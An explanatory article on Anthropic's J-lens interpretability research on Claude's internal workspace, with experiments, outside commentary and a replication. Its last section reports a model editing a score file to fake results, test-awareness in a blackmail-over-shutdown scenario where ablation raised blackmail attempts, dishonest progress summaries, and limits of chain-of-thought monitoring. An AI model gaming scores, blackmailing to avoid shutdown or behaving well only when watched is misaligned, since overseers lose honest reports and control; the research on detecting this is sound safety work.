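Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse networks as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, or to train bridged ones on narrow but important behaviour such as deception. When Leo Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and that people might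 need automated tools to understand them.

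## Reading the working memory of a large language model

The circuits of a leading language model would be far too large to work out by hand, but people may be able to read its intermediate results without knowing the circuits that compute them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an attempt to do this at Anthropic, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike a network that only adds or plays Sokoban, Claude answers questions on almost any subject. The team found that a small part of its activations, which software can translate into a list of words, strongly influences reasoning that takes several steps. The model does much of its routine work without this part.

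### Searching for what a model could say

The team started from global workspace theory, an account of the human brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed. In this theory, specialised parts of the brain handle sights, words and movements separately and without awareness. A person becomes aware of information when it enters the workspace, a small shared store that all these parts can access. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind or use it for a new task. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether a language model has experiences.

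Researchers often find out what people are aware of by asking them. The team therefore looked for activations that make a model more likely to output a particular word, now or later. A language model outputs only words, so finding such activations would not be surprising. The team mainly wanted to know whether the model also uses these activations to reason about things that never appear in its output.

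### The Jacobian lens

After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score. The simplest way to read an earlier layer, called the logit lens, is to apply W there as well, skipping the layers in between. It works fairly well in late layers but often fails in earlier ones, because the later layers rearrange information as well as add to it.

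The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this rearrangement. Let h be the activations at one token in a chosen layer, and z the final activations at the same token or a later one. A Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives that gives the change in each number in z for a small change in each number in h. The team computed such tables by backpropagation for about 1,000 passages of text and averaged them:

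J = average of ∂z/∂h, over passages and pairs of tokens

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step. Each layer has its own J. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output.

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers, and the layers after the chosen one swap them. The activations h are 0.2 and 3, so J × h is 3 and 0.2. The table leaves out the rescaling.

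| Word | Row of W | Logit lens score | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 3 |
| Paris | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.2 |

The logit lens ranks "Paris" first because it reads the numbers in the wrong order. The J-lens ranks "spider" first.

A gradient heat map uses the derivatives for one image, whereas the J-lens averages derivatives over many unrelated passages. Derivatives from a single passage would mix an activation's general tendency to make the model output "spider" with its role in that passage. Averaging keeps the general tendency, but the result is only approximate for any particular text.

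*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. The test only read the activations, so it does not show that the model used the word.

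In Claude, the lists are mostly noise for the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, they often name things that appear in neither the input nor the output. For example, when Claude was given code with an error that nobody had pointed out, the list contained "ERROR". In the last few layers, the lists mostly show the next token.

### The J-space and the concept swap

Multiplying a word's row of W by J gives that word's direction in the chosen layer. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has numbers, so some sum of these directions could match almost any activation. To make the description informative, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many directions a sum can use. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few word directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the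 closest such sum, and the rest is its non-J-space part.

To set the limit of 25, the team added word directions one at a time until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 directions.

These directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Most of what varies inside the model is therefore missing from the list of words, and much of what is missing seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. *J-Space* points out that a tenth of the variance is not the same as a tenth of the model's dimensions or a tenth of its information.

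Twenty-five words also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the J-lens lists at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words were animals, nearly all of them appeared in the lists once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The lists were therefore showing the category rather than a memory of each word.

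To test whether the model uses a concept, the team swapped it for another. The program works out how much of each word's direction the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything else unchanged:

new h = h + V × (c′ − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and c′ holds the same amounts in reverse order. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activations are (3.3, 0.4, 2). The activations contain 3 of "spider", 0.5 of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Swapping the two amounts and keeping the remainder gives (2.3, 2.4, 2). The program has to solve for both amounts together because the two directions overlap. Taking the dot product of the original activations with the "ant" direction alone would give 2.3, although they contain only 0.5 of "ant".

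### Two traces

In the first trace, the model completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens lists of the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every token changed the answer to "6". The later layers evidently use the swapped part of the activations to retrieve the animal's number of legs.

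In the second trace, Claude Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and correctly answered 49. The calculation requires two intermediate results, 4 + 17 = 21 and 21 × 2 = 42. In the first third of the layers, 21, 42 and 49 were all absent from the lists. They then rose together until they separated around 71% of the way through the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the lists first, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers.

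The team confirmed this order by swapping activations at different depths. The depths that mattered for each number matched those the J-lens had shown. The boundaries between the steps may be less sharp than they look, because the team examined only 25 evenly spaced layers, as Nanda notes in his commentary on the paper.

Both traces show which intermediate results the model held, and the second also shows their order. Neither shows how the model found 21, because the list of words would look the same whether the model placed the numbers on circles, as the small addition network did, or used another method.

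The J-lens can also reveal plans, much as probes did in the Sokoban network. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". At the start of that line, "fight" was already in the lists. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

### Tests on many prompts

Gurnee and colleagues tested how often such swaps work by writing 50 prompts that, like the one about the spider, require the model to find an unstated fact and then use it. They counted a swap as successful if the answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely one. Swaps succeeded 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

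A swap could also change the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", and the direction for "ant" some of the direction for "6". To check for this, the team compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that it acts before the model has worked out the answer.

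A second test found the concepts without the J-lens. For each unstated concept, the team averaged the activations from several prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting probe direction into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

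| What the team swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the J-lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Most of the 28% success rate depended on the concept re-entering the J-space, rather than on a second copy elsewhere that the model also reasons with. The last test kept the concept's J-space values as they were before the swap, at every token and layer, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space. Success fell to 6%. This is the best evidence that the J-space is where the model keeps such concepts for reasoning, because it compares two parts of the same probe.

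A shared memory should also let many different processes use the same entry. One test of this used 16 kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way each time changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

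Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Number swaps may therefore have worked poorly either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because it keeps them in directions that do not match the ones the J-lens finds. In the first case, the arithmetic trace is less typical than it looks.

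### Work that bypasses the J-space

The same piece of information can pass through the J-space in one task and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then replaced the language's name in the J-space with that of another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the team had inserted.

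The word "Spanish" appeared in the lists about equally often in all these tasks. The lists alone therefore could not show which answers depended on it, which is the usual weakness of a probe.

In other tasks, the information does not appear in the lists at all. A model that continues text with lines of fixed width must track the length of each line to break it in the right place. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the lists, and a swap that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

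The team then removed most of the J-space's contents at once. At every token, they found the ten most active word directions and deleted the activation's component along each. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. The damage increased with the number of layers in which they did this.

Even the strongest version had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, judging whether a review was positive or recognising ungrammatical sentences. Most predictions of the next word in ordinary text also changed little. But accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, and summaries, translations, analogies, sonnets and answers to trivia questions were much worse than those of an undamaged Claude Haiku 4.5.

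Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, which they acknowledge is hard to draw in advance. A trivia question may require only one fact, yet performance on trivia fell while performance on multiple-choice questions did not, perhaps because the choices were already in the text. They also suggest that a task could count as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition and would predict nothing.

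### How far the workspace comparison goes

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark because it provides a version of their theory whose mechanism researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the workspace appeared through training, without anyone designing it. They also describe two important differences from the brain.

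The first difference is recurrence. In the brain, loops between regions keep the contents of the workspace active, so a person can hold a thought and work on it for as long as necessary. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache allow that a series of layers can partly replace a loop, and that the model can read its own earlier output. But within one pass, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take.

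The second is ignition. As a barely visible picture gets clearer, brain activity jumps rather than rising gradually, and the person either sees the picture or does not. Dehaene and Naccache said in their first draft that the paper had not shown this, and proposed a test with inputs of varying strength.

The Anthropic team then blended the input numbers for two countries' names in different proportions. In early layers, the activations reflected the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, where readable lists begin, they sharply switched to representing one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache added this result to their commentary but still say that ignition is not fully demonstrated. They are unsure whether the J-space's limits resemble those of a human workspace.

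Other researchers, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form one connected memory. Some representations might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms and with little effect on each other.

The paper offers evidence that J-lens directions share mechanisms. The layers of neurons amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and certain attention heads specialise in copying them from token to token. Butlin and his co-authors consider this evidence inconclusive. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output, so it would probably find influential directions even if they had little else in common.

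### A replication with mixed results

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer. They averaged over only 25 short passages. Nanda says the core claims held up, but the individual results vary considerably.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak but positive effect |
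| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Finding concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The spider and arithmetic traces in Claude are therefore among the results least supported by the tests on Qwen. In the two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better, which suggests that the swaps may have worked by the less interesting route. Many of the questions involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda thinks these questions were probably too easy to require real intermediate steps. He says mistakes by his team or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the other two failures.

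He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, especially for planned rhymes and arithmetic. He thinks it shows that the model has a working memory, which the J-lens captures only approximately. He is less sure about the finer details of that memory and whether they apply to other models.

The team also found that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the J-lens lists when the model read ambiguous sentences. Pushing the activations away from these phrases' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a poem in rhyme. Nanda suggests that the phrases mark a process of working out what kind of text the model is reading. If so, a J-lens list can occasionally show a step of an algorithm as well as a variable. But these results are preliminary, and deleting the directions instead of pushing against them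 had little effect.

### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to manipulate a model, appears as two separate words, so the reader has to realise they belong together. A concept with no suitable word may be spread over many unrelated ones or be missing from the list. Gurnee and colleagues have a first method for finding directions for longer phrases, but think it needs improvement.

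The lists also leave out relations between concepts. If "dog", "man" and "bite" all appear, a reader cannot tell who bit whom. A row in NS-VQA's table, by contrast, records which colour belongs to which object.

Some lists make no sense even in the middle layers. The team does not know whether these contain noise, concepts without a name, or something meaningful that people do not recognise. It is also unclear whether the first third of the layers has no readable contents or the J-lens cannot find them. Nor has anyone explained how the model selects what enters the J-space.

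The method, however, takes little computation and needs no labelled examples. It does not change the model, so it does not reduce accuracy. Nanda reports that averaging over ten passages works almost as well as averaging over 1,000. His team built a rough J-lens for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour, using four passages and eight graphics chips. Most of the effort goes into designing and running interventions to find out whether a word on the list matters.

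### Thoughts that the model does not write down

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for signs of misconduct that a model's output would not reveal. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the J-lens lists.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before it wrote anything, which suggested that it recognised the situation as a test. When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

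Recognising the test therefore seems to have been one reason for the good behaviour, though the model still refused in most runs. Nanda suggests the effect may have another cause, because removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write such words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He expects some of the effect to be real but says this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

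His objection applies because the model's own text serves as a second working memory. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, contrasts this written scratchpad with the J-space, where the model can hold concepts without writing them down. People can read all of the written text without a probe or a lens.

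The two memories can partly replace each other. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's contents, the model did much better on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. Once the model has written down a result such as 21, it no longer has to keep it in its activations. Writing also removes the limit on the number of steps, since each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers. But the model adds only one token to the text at a time, so the text holds far less detail than the activations.

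Training a model on written reflections can apparently also change what it holds in its silent memory. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on honesty when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" had become more common in the J-lens lists, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22.

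Written reasoning is easy to read but does not always reflect how a model reached its output. The reasons that the Alpamayo driving models write often do not match the path they plan. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier Anthropic research in which a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A written step is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer.

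Nanda considers written reasoning extremely useful for monitoring today's models, because the hardest tasks require more steps than one pass through the layers allows, so models must write down intermediate results. Larger models can do more in a single pass, so they may need to write less and may come to leave the most worrying steps out of the text. He does not expect monitoring of written reasoning to work forever and sees tools like the J-lens as a backup. These tools might also fail on future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of text, since long training could move their internal concepts away from human words.
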